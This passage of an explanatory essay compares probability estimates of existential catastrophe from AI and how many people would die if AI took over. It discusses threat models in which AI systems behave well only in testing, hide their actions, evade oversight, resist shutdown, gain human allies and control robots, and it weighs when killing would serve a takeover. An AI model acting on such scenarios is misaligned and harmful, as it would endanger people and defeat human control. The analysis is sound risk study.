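The bar means "given", so each factor is the probability of a step in a world where every earlier step has already happened. Mathematicians call this formula the chain rule. Using a step's overall probability instead can give a badly wrong result. Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and the organisers of a match cancel 60% of the time when it rains but almost never otherwise. The overall chance of cancellation is then about 20%. The chance of rain and a cancellation is 30% × 60%, or 18%, but multiplying 30% by the overall 20% gives only 6%.

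### Six steps to losing control

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the chain rule to estimate the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. He considers systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a fairly accurate model of what power over people would make possible. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. Because power helps with almost any objective, he expects an APS system with a badly set objective to have an incentive to seek power.

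| What has to happen by 2070 | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
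| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Steps 3 and 5 lower the total most. On step 3, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before release, and he thinks regulation and liability would make companies hesitate. But a system might behave well only during testing, or a company might release a system despite doubts about it in order to keep up with competitors. On step 5, he points out that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Damage on that scale is far less severe than humanity permanently losing power, and governments might react in time.

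He puts little weight on the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10% depending on his mood. He also suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that his friends and colleagues, who mostly worry about AI, have influenced him.

In May 2022 he raised the overall figure to more than 10%. A moderate change to two of the steps, raising both from 40% to 57%, would be enough to double the figure.

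### The same steps with other people's numbers

Nate Soares, who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thought the report's conclusion was far too optimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave his own quick estimates for the six steps, which multiply to 69%. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument. They made estimates alone, then challenged one another's views as a team, and gave final answers in May 2023.

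| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 69% | 0.2% |

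None of Soares's probabilities is more than two and a half times Carlsmith's, but his total is thirteen times as high. The differences are all in the same direction, so they compound when the six probabilities are multiplied together.

The superforecasters' figures for the first three steps are all higher than Carlsmith's, and multiply to 42% against his 21%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would be able to build APS systems, would have reason to, and would find safe ones much harder to make. Their last three figures multiply to 0.5%, against his 25%, so almost all of their optimism is about what happens after dangerous systems exist. Part of it concerns values, since step 6 is about whether a world without human control would be a catastrophe, which Carlsmith regards as largely an ethical question. But replacing their 40% for that step with his 95% would only raise the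 product of all six figures from 0.2% to 0.5%. The main disagreement is over whether anyone would stop the damage before it spread to all of humanity.

Soares and Carlsmith argued about whether an AI disaster could serve as a warning. Soares thought that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so humanity might never get a warning of that size. He also expected people to waste any warning they did get, and cited his prediction that even after Covid-19 the world would not ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling. He still thought that if a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before anyone brought it under control, governments might ban research on such systems and even threaten to bomb large computing centres. Soares accepted that such an event might be enough, but thought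 it very unlikely that a system would be capable of that much harm and no more.

The superforecasters' product of 0.2% is also well below the 1% they gave when asked for the overall probability. The medians for different steps can come from different people, so their product need not match anyone's belief. The forecasters may also have set some steps too low. In separate questions, they gave a 40% chance of AGI (AI that matches skilled humans at most intellectual work) by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Those multiply to 2.4%. The later deadline explains some of the increase, but the group's answers still imply three rather different probabilities for roughly the same risk.

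### Do more steps mean a lower answer?

Soares objects to the method as well as the numbers. He argues that people who want to look reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step something near 50%. When the probabilities for n steps are multiplied, the result tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects this habit. He calls the mistake the multi-stage fallacy.

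Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and added a version with three steps: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones disempower humanity catastrophically (20%). That comes to 4.6%, close to the original, but this is weak evidence against the objection because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Soares ran a better test on his own estimates. He got 77% from the three-step version, guessed that the six-step version would give less, and got 69% when he filled it in. He thought both figures were too low. The extra steps lowered his answer by 8 percentage points, much less than the gap between him and Carlsmith.

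People make this error because they find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. The standard example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who broke Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into a series of hurdles. If Trump was a very effective campaigner, that would help him over every hurdle, so clearing the first few should have raised his odds of clearing the rest.

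A made-up case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that governments and companies will turn out to be either careful or careless about AI, with equal probability. Two steps towards catastrophe each have a 10% chance if they are careful and a 90% chance if they are careless. Each step has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those gives 25%. The correct figure is

$$0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 41\%$$

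Once the first step happens, the careless world becomes much more likely, and the chance of the second step is 82%. Carlsmith told Soares he was considering revising step 5 for this kind of reason, because a world where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage may be one where much worse will follow.

Multiplying can still be right despite this objection, because some predictions do need many things to go a particular way. Carlsmith's example is someone who wins the lottery and is soon afterwards struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A person who guesses the probability of a complicated event in one go can also overlook a step it requires. The chain rule is exact if the inputs are right, so the practical problem is estimating the conditional probabilities well. One check is to merge neighbouring steps. Carlsmith's steps 4 and 5 imply that, if steps 1 to 3 come true, misaligned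 AI has a 26% chance of disempowering nearly everyone. A reader who accepts the probability of each step but finds 26% much too low has probably underestimated how much step 4 raises the probability of step 5.

Soares himself suggested building a chain of requirements for survival too. Someone might say that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-conscious research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, which leaves 77.5% for doom. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but used them to show that whichever outcome gets the long list of requirements tends to look unlikely. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't require all three, since people might solve an easy problem in less than 20 years, or succeed without a particularly competent research culture.

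The same reply applies to Carlsmith's own chain, because a catastrophe doesn't require all six of his steps. A scientist might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or people might release one by mistake. Carlsmith therefore describes his total as a lower bound, even for the danger he was studying, though he would add only a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios.

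Carlsmith's figure leaves out much more if a reader treats it as the total risk from AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, sort the risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as by designing a pathogen. Systemic risks come from how AI changes institutions, such as when it concentrates power among a few people or makes people too dependent on it to run their own affairs. Carlsmith's chain leaves out both because neither requires an AI system to malfunction. These omitted risks may be larger than the one he estimates. The review essay *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, for example, rates the danger from people using AI about three times as high as the danger from misaligned AI. A full P(doom) needs a separate estimate for each threat model, with any overlap counted once.

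### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, approach the problem from the other end. They list four ways in which humanity might survive and ask how likely each is to fail. In a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody manages to build extremely powerful AI. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems that do have destructive goals (oversight). Doom requires all four to fail:

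$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

Here each s is the chance that one safeguard works, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four safeguards is 50% likely to fail, P(doom) is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each is 90% likely to fail, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The philosophers also calculate P(doom) for several imaginary people.

| | Technical plateau works | Cultural plateau works | Alignment works | Oversight works | P(doom) |
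|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but their probabilities of survival, about 34% and 99.99%, differ only by a factor of about three. Saying that two people differ a thousandfold on AI risk may therefore be true but make their disagreement about the future sound stranger than it is.

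Cappelen and colleagues estimate P(doom) at 5% or more. To justify this, they imagine someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity, which leaves a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To keep P(doom) below 5%, this person must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would then work. Cappelen and colleagues think such confidence is hard to defend, because they see a serious obstacle to each way of surviving. Companies and governments are spending heavily on more capable AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban needs worldwide agreement among competitors who would each gain by breaking it. AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources or human attempts to control them.

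The risk that oversight fails accumulates over time. Every method relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and has to keep working for as long as dangerous systems exist. A 0.1% risk each year, independent from one year to the next, adds up to an 86% risk over 2,000 years. Keeping the total below 5% over the same period would require an annual risk under about 1 in 39,000. People could use AI to improve the safeguards, and if that made each century safer than the last, the total might stay low. The philosophers expect new abilities to outpace the safeguards sometimes, and think that after enough of these dangerous periods, one would be fatal.

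The 2,000 years in that sum is a realistic period for Cappelen and colleagues, who are concerned with the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's deadline is 2070. They also define doom differently, as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices in their own lives. They leave out futures in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of personal freedom, and Carlsmith would count most of those futures. Their "at least 5%" and his original 5% are therefore estimates of different things, so the similar figures don't show that the two methods agree.

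### Safeguards that fail together

A list of safeguards has the same weakness as a chain of steps towards doom, since both multiply things that all have to go wrong. In the made-up case of careful and careless worlds, suppose there are now four safeguards. Each fails 90% of the time in the careless world and 10% of the time in the careful one, so each is 50% likely to fail overall. If the failures were independent, P(doom) would be 6.25%. With the shared cause, it is

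$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 = 33\%$$

Anyone who fills in the philosophers' table with a general impression of each safeguard could therefore be wrong by a factor of five. The formula avoids this error if the user estimates each safeguard's chance of working given that the earlier ones have failed. For oversight, that means imagining a world where the science was feasible, nobody enforced a ban and the systems' goals conflicted with human survival. A person who gives oversight a 50% chance of working in general should probably give it less in that world.

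Cappelen and colleagues first say that the obstacles to the four safeguards are structurally independent, but later concede that the obstacles to alignment and oversight overlap. The fallible methods that undermine oversight also make it hard to be sure that a system's goals are safe. And if AI systems are in conflict with humanity, they will be harder to control. Both points suggest that the moderate optimist's 6.25% is too low for someone whose 50% figures are general impressions.

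Carlsmith's total is too low if he overlooks a route to catastrophe, whereas the philosophers' total is too high if they overlook a way of surviving. For example, a fifth safeguard with a 50% chance of working would cut the 6.25% figure to about 3.1%. The philosophers mention several unusual possibilities, including a permanent stalemate between rival AI systems, and treat most of them as special cases of alignment or oversight. They also suggest adding a category for other ways to survive, but don't expect it to bring anyone's estimate near the strong optimist's 0.01%.

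### How one calculation reached 2.76%

Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, started with 11 claims that would each undermine the case for doom, collected by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates on the subject. He gave each claim a probability, such as 15% for the claim that AGI won't arrive by 2040 and 30% for the claim that intelligence brings moral goodness. He then used a flowchart of the claims to calculate a baseline P(doom) of 30.63%. He multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom have failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters expect humanity to be fine, and by 0.6 because AI developers and top officials don't act as though they expect to die, which gave him 2.76%.

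$$0.3063 \times 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 = 2.76\%$$

Robins calls the three numbers Bayes factors but mistakenly multiplies the probability by them instead of the odds, p/(1 − p). A Bayes factor compares how likely a piece of evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Multiplying a probability by one can give an impossible result, since a factor of 2 would turn 60% into 120%. A probability of 30.63% corresponds to odds of 0.44. Multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.040, which is a probability of 3.8%. That is more than a third higher than the published answer, but still low by the standards of people who work on AI safety.

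The factors affect the result more than this slip does. They multiply to 0.09, so under Robins's method even a baseline of 100% would have produced 9%. As one reader pointed out, the 11 claims take up most of his essay but can only move the answer between 0 and 9%. The factors also overlap. Superforecasters already know that past predictions of doom have failed, and they have presumably noticed how AI companies behave, so multiplying all three factors counts some of the same evidence more than once.

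The superforecaster factor has the most influence, and its basis is weak. Robins cites an average of 0.12% from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. According to his readers, the institute deliberately recruited forecasters who were sceptical about AI risk, so the average is poor evidence about superforecasters in general. The study's question also covered only extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, not futures in which people live on under AI control. Without this factor, the corrected answer would be about 17%.

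Robins's third factor assumes that the people closest to the technology would stop if they thought it might kill them. A reader who works in government would leave top officials out of the calculation, saying they know far less about emerging risks than Robins supposes. Another reader quoted Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but trusted humanity to meet it. Some developers evidently keep working despite believing the danger is serious, including Hubinger, who estimates it at more than 10%.

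Robins says that several of his inputs are guesses. Before he calculated his P(doom), he thought it was between 1 and 5%, and he warns readers to be suspicious of a long calculation that confirms what its author already believed.

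## If AI used force, how many people would die?

Carlsmith's chain of steps ends with humanity permanently losing power, which could leave almost everyone alive or almost everyone dead. An estimate of extinction by direct attack depends on whether AI systems could defeat humanity, whether they could kill everyone, and whether their aims would lead them to do it. Evidence on one of these points may be of little use for judging the others. For example, an army can win a war without being able to find every survivor, and an army that could find them may have no reason to kill them.

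### Could AI systems defeat humanity?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity even if no single system was cleverer than a capable person. He defined defeat as killing, enslaving or forcibly containing all of humanity. He set aside why AI systems would try to do this, and assumed that people keep building systems that coordinate to overthrow humanity.

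Earlier writers such as Nick Bostrom had mostly imagined a superintelligence that invents decisive weapons or manipulates people with superhuman skill. Karnofsky's argument relied instead on the number of AIs. Training a large AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the computers to run many copies. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and assuming such a system arrives around 2036, he calculated that the computing power used in training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. He thought the number might reach billions, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

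The inputs are uncertain, but the argument holds even if they are wrong by a large margin. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumed, there would still be tens of millions of copies, or more than ten for every member of the US armed forces.

Software has no body, and people can switch off the computers it runs on. Karnofsky agreed that this would make things harder for the AI systems, but he expected such a large population to find computers outside its developers' control, probably with the help of human allies. He also expected companies and armies to put AI in charge of vehicles, robots and weapons because doing so would benefit them. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often works on national security, have also warned that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although they think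 the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings.

The assumption that AI systems would side with one another matters more than the exact number of copies. If rival companies and governments each have loyal systems, an uprising by some of them would meet resistance from the rest. Karnofsky argues that a balance of power among humans gives no protection if the AI systems' aims are closer to each other's than to ours. Readers debated this in the comments on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). One saw no reason why AI systems would cooperate more easily with one another than with people, since bargaining is difficult for everybody. Another pointed out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered much of the world. That example shows that attackers don't need to be united, but not that AI systems would see themselves as on the same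 side.

The same discussion covered the physical obstacles to an AI growing more powerful. It would need energy, raw materials, cooling, money and machines that can handle objects, and would face laws, security measures and competitors. One participant thought that no system, however intelligent, could get past all of these in hours or days. His opponent agreed, but expected AI to go from doing a fifth of AI research to all of it in a little over three years, and from AGI to superintelligence in under six months. So the physical obstacles are a good argument against a sudden victory, but a weaker one against Karnofsky's scenario, in which people spend years building the infrastructure themselves.

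A slower build-up would give people more time to notice. The first AI system to attack humanity might also be too weak to win, and its failure would alert people to the danger. Karnofsky expected some warning signs, but compared the situation to a civil war, where rebels mostly wait until they see a real chance of winning and then move quickly. On that view, the failed attempts would come from the systems that were worst at judging their chances, and people might learn less from them than they hoped.

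The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, found that today's AI systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do that, they would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so these abilities are a matter of degree.

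### Could they kill everyone?

In May 2025, RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They examined only whether an AI could wipe out the whole species. They did not count the collapse of civilisation or consider whether an AI would try to cause extinction.

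Nuclear war was the least convincing of their three scenarios. Nine countries hold more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched every one, enough people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to rebuild the population. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the study's finding that there is "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons.

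They took engineered pandemics more seriously, though killing the last survivors would be difficult. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, the extinction threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament, an attack would have to kill all but about one person in 1.6 million. Many communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and an AI would have to reach them too. The team could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely way for an AI to cause extinction, but would not rule it out.

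Ordinary climate change would not be enough either, since people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide, and the team concluded that enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. This scenario came closest to refuting their hypothesis. They also found AI's contribution hardest to identify here, because a human group with the same factories and aim would be just as dangerous.

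In any of the scenarios, an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it, or deceive them, until it was too late to stop it
- the ability to keep operating without human maintenance

Vermeer thinks an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, though he considers it plausible that someone will build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Maintenance is a serious obstacle for now, because power stations and data centres would stop working as people died, and the AI would shut down before it could finish. How long that remains true depends on progress in robotics. The study also allows for a slower extinction, because a small population living in the ruins would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

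The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that the study considers events in the wrong order. It argues that once an AI has control, killing a population becomes easy, as genocides carried out with simple technology have shown. The AI would also not need to hurry, since humans would probably never regain control.

The objection limits what forecasters can conclude from the RAND study. AI would need secrecy and persuasion only while people could still stop the attack, and isolated communities are much harder to reach in a month than in a century. The study is therefore good evidence that AI could not easily kill everyone while governments still function, but weak evidence about what would happen after a takeover. By then, only the first and last of the four requirements would still be difficult to meet, and even the first may not be necessary,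 because people can die from a process that nobody set up to kill them.

### Deaths that no AI decided on

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers scenarios in which all or almost all humans die. It sorts them by who, if anyone, intended to kill, and illustrates each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
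|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots come to dominate the economy and then politics. Farmland goes to solar panels and other infrastructure for machines, and most people starve. |
| States | Automated defences answer each border violation with a larger attack until the war is global. |
| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases deadly pathogens. |
| Individuals | A small group that wants humanity gone plans and rehearses an attack with AI. |
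| AI systems | Two AI systems seize power through a war, build an economy that needs no people, and use the survivors as raw material. |

Some events fit several rows, so Critch and Tsimerman assign each one to the first row that fits. They also count a killer who meant to destroy only an enemy but whose war or attack spread to nearly everyone. This follows the principle in criminal law that someone who shoots at one person and kills another is still guilty of murder.

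The intent to kill comes from an AI system in only one of the five rows. A P(doom) figure that covers only hostile AI would leave out the other four, even though advanced AI is essential to each of them. The taxonomy gives no probabilities, so we can't tell from it how much such a figure would miss. Two or three of the rows may account for nearly all the risk.

The story in which nobody sets out to cause extinction is the most relevant to the RAND study, which concluded that extinction by any of its three methods would be implausible unless someone deliberately sought it. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, robots win legal rights, earn most of the money and eventually outvote people. Agriculture becomes less profitable than serving machines. The robots kill some violent protesters, but most of the deaths come from hunger and from pollution that doesn't harm machines. This could happen only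 if people went along with each stage, including the early ones when they could still refuse. Some people may also survive in remote places. Critch and Tsimerman require only that almost everyone die, while Vermeer's team at RAND would not have counted it as extinction if a few thousand people survived.

Even in the last row, the final deaths have little to do with taking control, because the AI systems already rule by then. The survivors live comfortably until the machine economy has a use for the material in their bodies.

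### How many would die after a takeover?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates the death toll in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If misaligned AI takes over, he expects about 50% of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. The 50% is an average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

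These figures depend on his definitions. A takeover means that misaligned systems seize effectively all power, excluding cases where they acquire it through deals with humans that they largely honour. His definition of death is broader than the medical one and includes, for example, altering people's brains without their consent until they are effectively someone else. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years.

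| Cause of death, given a takeover | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die | 15% |
| An aim to kill people, or to do something equivalent to them | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| The struggle for power and efforts to secure it | 25% of people on average, if industrial growth does not cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |
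| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

The total follows from the extinction figure and one further estimate, that about 35% of people would die on average in the worlds where humanity survives:

$$0.25 \times 100\% + 0.75 \times 35\% \approx 51\%$$

Industrial growth is the largest source of extinction in this estimate. AI systems with complete power might expand their industry until it boiled the oceans or took the Earth apart for materials, killing people as a by-product. Greenblatt thinks this would certainly happen if the systems had no reason to keep humans alive. But keeping humans alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month, and he estimates that it would take well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. That might only provide a shelter on a ruined planet, though he thinks preserving the Earth itself would probably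 also take less than a billionth.

Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the systems would have at least this slight motivation to spare people. They might care a little about people as a result of their training. Someone else, such as an alien civilisation they expect to meet, might also reward them for sparing humanity. He includes "acausal" trade here, meaning bargains between parties that never communicate but can predict what the other would do.

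A slight motivation might not be enough. An impatient AI could find even a month's delay too expensive, although impatient systems would also have less interest in a long campaign to take over. Several AI systems might be racing each other, so that whichever stopped to protect people would fall behind. Or a system might simply never get round to it, as human organisations often fail to do cheap things that are nobody's priority. He first puts the chance of such a failure at 20%, then lowers it to 15% because some systems might care about humans a good deal more than slightly. The chance that concern for people exists and is sufficient then comes to

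$$0.85 \times (1 - 0.15) \approx 72\%$$

That leaves 28%. He rounds down to 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid growth in the first place.

An AI's slight concern for people would do little to protect them during the takeover itself, when killing could decide whether the AI won. Greenblatt expects more deaths if the AI systems are weaker, because human resistance is a greater threat to a weak system. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and the more rogue systems there are, the more likely it is that at least one would gain from mass death. However, an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to limit the killing.

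A comment on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares a takeover to a coup, since coups are surprisingly bloodless and their leaders often do best by avoiding bloodshed. Several readers rejected the comparison, arguing that coup leaders want a population to rule and fear sanctions if they massacre it, while an AI would need neither subjects nor trading partners. For an AI only slightly more capable than humanity, killing nearly everyone would remove the one opponent able to launch missiles or build a rival system.

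Greenblatt replied that mass killing is also risky because it would provoke the strongest possible response from the survivors, so an AI that was steadily gaining influence could do better by waiting. He cited *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI development in which the systems kill people only at the end, when it makes almost no difference to whether they win. He also asked how much an AI would gain by killing 90% of people instead of 30%. Both sides seem right about different systems, because an AI has a motive to kill early if it is barely strong enough to win, but not if it is gaining power safely. The number of deaths in the struggle therefore depends on how far ahead of humanity the AI is when the conflict begins.

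### Would slight concern be enough?

Greenblatt's estimate is optimistic mostly because he gives an 85% chance that the systems would care at least a little. One reader of the Redwood Research notes accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at only 10 to 15%. Using 15% instead of 85% reduces the chance of sufficient concern from 72% to 13%. A high fraction of people would then almost certainly die from industrial growth alone.

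Soares and Paul Christiano had argued about the same point in 2023. Soares gave several reasons why an AI that was completely indifferent to people would kill them. It could use the energy in living things, and if it enclosed the sun to capture the light, the Earth would freeze. People might also build another superintelligence that could rival it. He expected humans to fare like horses after the invention of the car. The number of horses fell steeply once they stopped being useful, and the rest survive mostly because some people like them. He thought getting an AI to like having humans around would save us, but that making it care even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as solving alignment completely.

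Christiano thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions, not 99%, and complained that Soares had poorly explained why the figure was not as low as 1%. He estimated that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many things they barely care about, such as respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a faint preference about whether humans live would outweigh such a small gain. He could think of no plausible account of how an AI's preferences form that would justify confidence that it had no such preference.

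He still put the risk at around half because he saw other reasons for killing. He thought the most likely cause was war between AI systems, which might need to grow quickly or seize what people depend on. Weak systems might kill a lot of people to win. Some systems might prefer outcomes that humans could not survive, such as turning the Earth into a data centre. He thought each of these was more likely than death through pure indifference.

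The two men disagreed less than it first appeared. Soares said his post covered only the case in which an AI is totally indifferent to humans, and that he had not thought much about other cases. He considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity to suit its own tastes, and he counted that as killing us. He also doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one of them to get decisively ahead.

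Another participant challenged Soares's claim that people would be too dangerous to leave alive, arguing that an advanced AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using much less than a trillionth of its resources. This seems a good answer for an AI whose position is secure, but it doesn't apply to people who are in the way while the outcome is still in doubt.

The more technical objection to Christiano and Greenblatt is that an AI could care slightly about humans and still devote no resources to them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches rather than spending 1% of her budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, but still prefer an extra galaxy to humans. Even a billionth of the reachable universe is a vast amount in absolute terms. One commenter estimated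 that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable for a second could instead perform as many calculations as all of today's computers would in three billion years.

In his replies in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt says he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI would give up a small share of whatever it has. Most people, including fairly strict utilitarians, would not kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain another galaxy, even if they learned that the galaxy was larger than they had thought. His critics think this is a human peculiarity that training would be unlikely to reproduce. One of them added that an AI might care equally about many other causes and could not delay its expansion for all of them.

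Greenblatt's argument requires AI systems to respect what existing beings want for themselves, but not to share human values in general. Systems that learn from human writing might well pick up that respect, since it appears there very often. It is much less clear whether a system misaligned enough to seize power would keep it, and no experiment has settled the question.

After the discussion he became a little more pessimistic. He gave a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves, and a 75% chance that trade would give them sufficient reason, provided they cared about that kind of trade and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agrees they are correlated, since a universe with few beings who care about humans would have few buyers as well as few kind AI systems,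 so the combined figure should be lower. He raised the chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity from around 25% to around 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

### A few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin argued in 2026 that intermediate death tolls are unlikely. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of the population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1 and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. If AI takes over, he expects about 89% of people to die. That fits his other figures if the 63% of cases with the fewest deaths involve no takeover and the middle cases kill about half of humanity on average.

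His main reason is that people would fight back against an AI doing something as destructive as boiling the oceans, so either they would defeat it early or it would have a motive to exterminate them. Billions could die as a by-product while the rest survived only if the AI cared enough about humans to choose a less lethal way of taking power, but was still willing to kill billions afterwards.

Levin also thinks that societies hold out for a long time and then fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of capacity, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. He compares the result to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around 35 or 50% of the passengers.

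He adds that a rogue AI may not weigh gains and losses as carefully as Greenblatt's argument supposes. He says that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or deliberately malicious persona. A future system that did the same might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, no matter how little it would give up by sparing humanity.

The aircraft comparison is the weakest part of this argument, and Levin calls it loose. Passengers are all in the same crash, while humanity is spread over a planet, which is why Vermeer's team thought the last survivors would be so hard to kill. An AI strong enough to destroy cities but not to reach every island could leave a large minority alive for years. The point about resistance is better, though it applies mainly to the period before the AI has won. Once it had complete control, people might be unable to resist,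 and the deaths from industrial growth that Greenblatt describes could follow without a fight.

Levin and Greenblatt may also disagree less about intermediate death tolls than they seem to. Greenblatt's 35% for worlds in which humanity survives is an average. It could describe many worlds that each lose a third of their people, or a mixture in which a third of worlds lose nearly everyone and the rest lose almost nobody. His notes suggest some of both. They differ more on the chance of near-total death after a takeover, which Levin's figures imply is about 78% (29 out of 37), counting the zoo.

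### From takeover to extinction

The chance of extinction through takeover is the chance of takeover multiplied by the chance of extinction given a takeover. Suppose several people all give a 20% chance of takeover this century and agree about how capable AI will become, how hard alignment is and whether anyone will stop a rogue system. Their figures for extinction can still differ widely, because they may disagree about how likely a takeover is to cause extinction.

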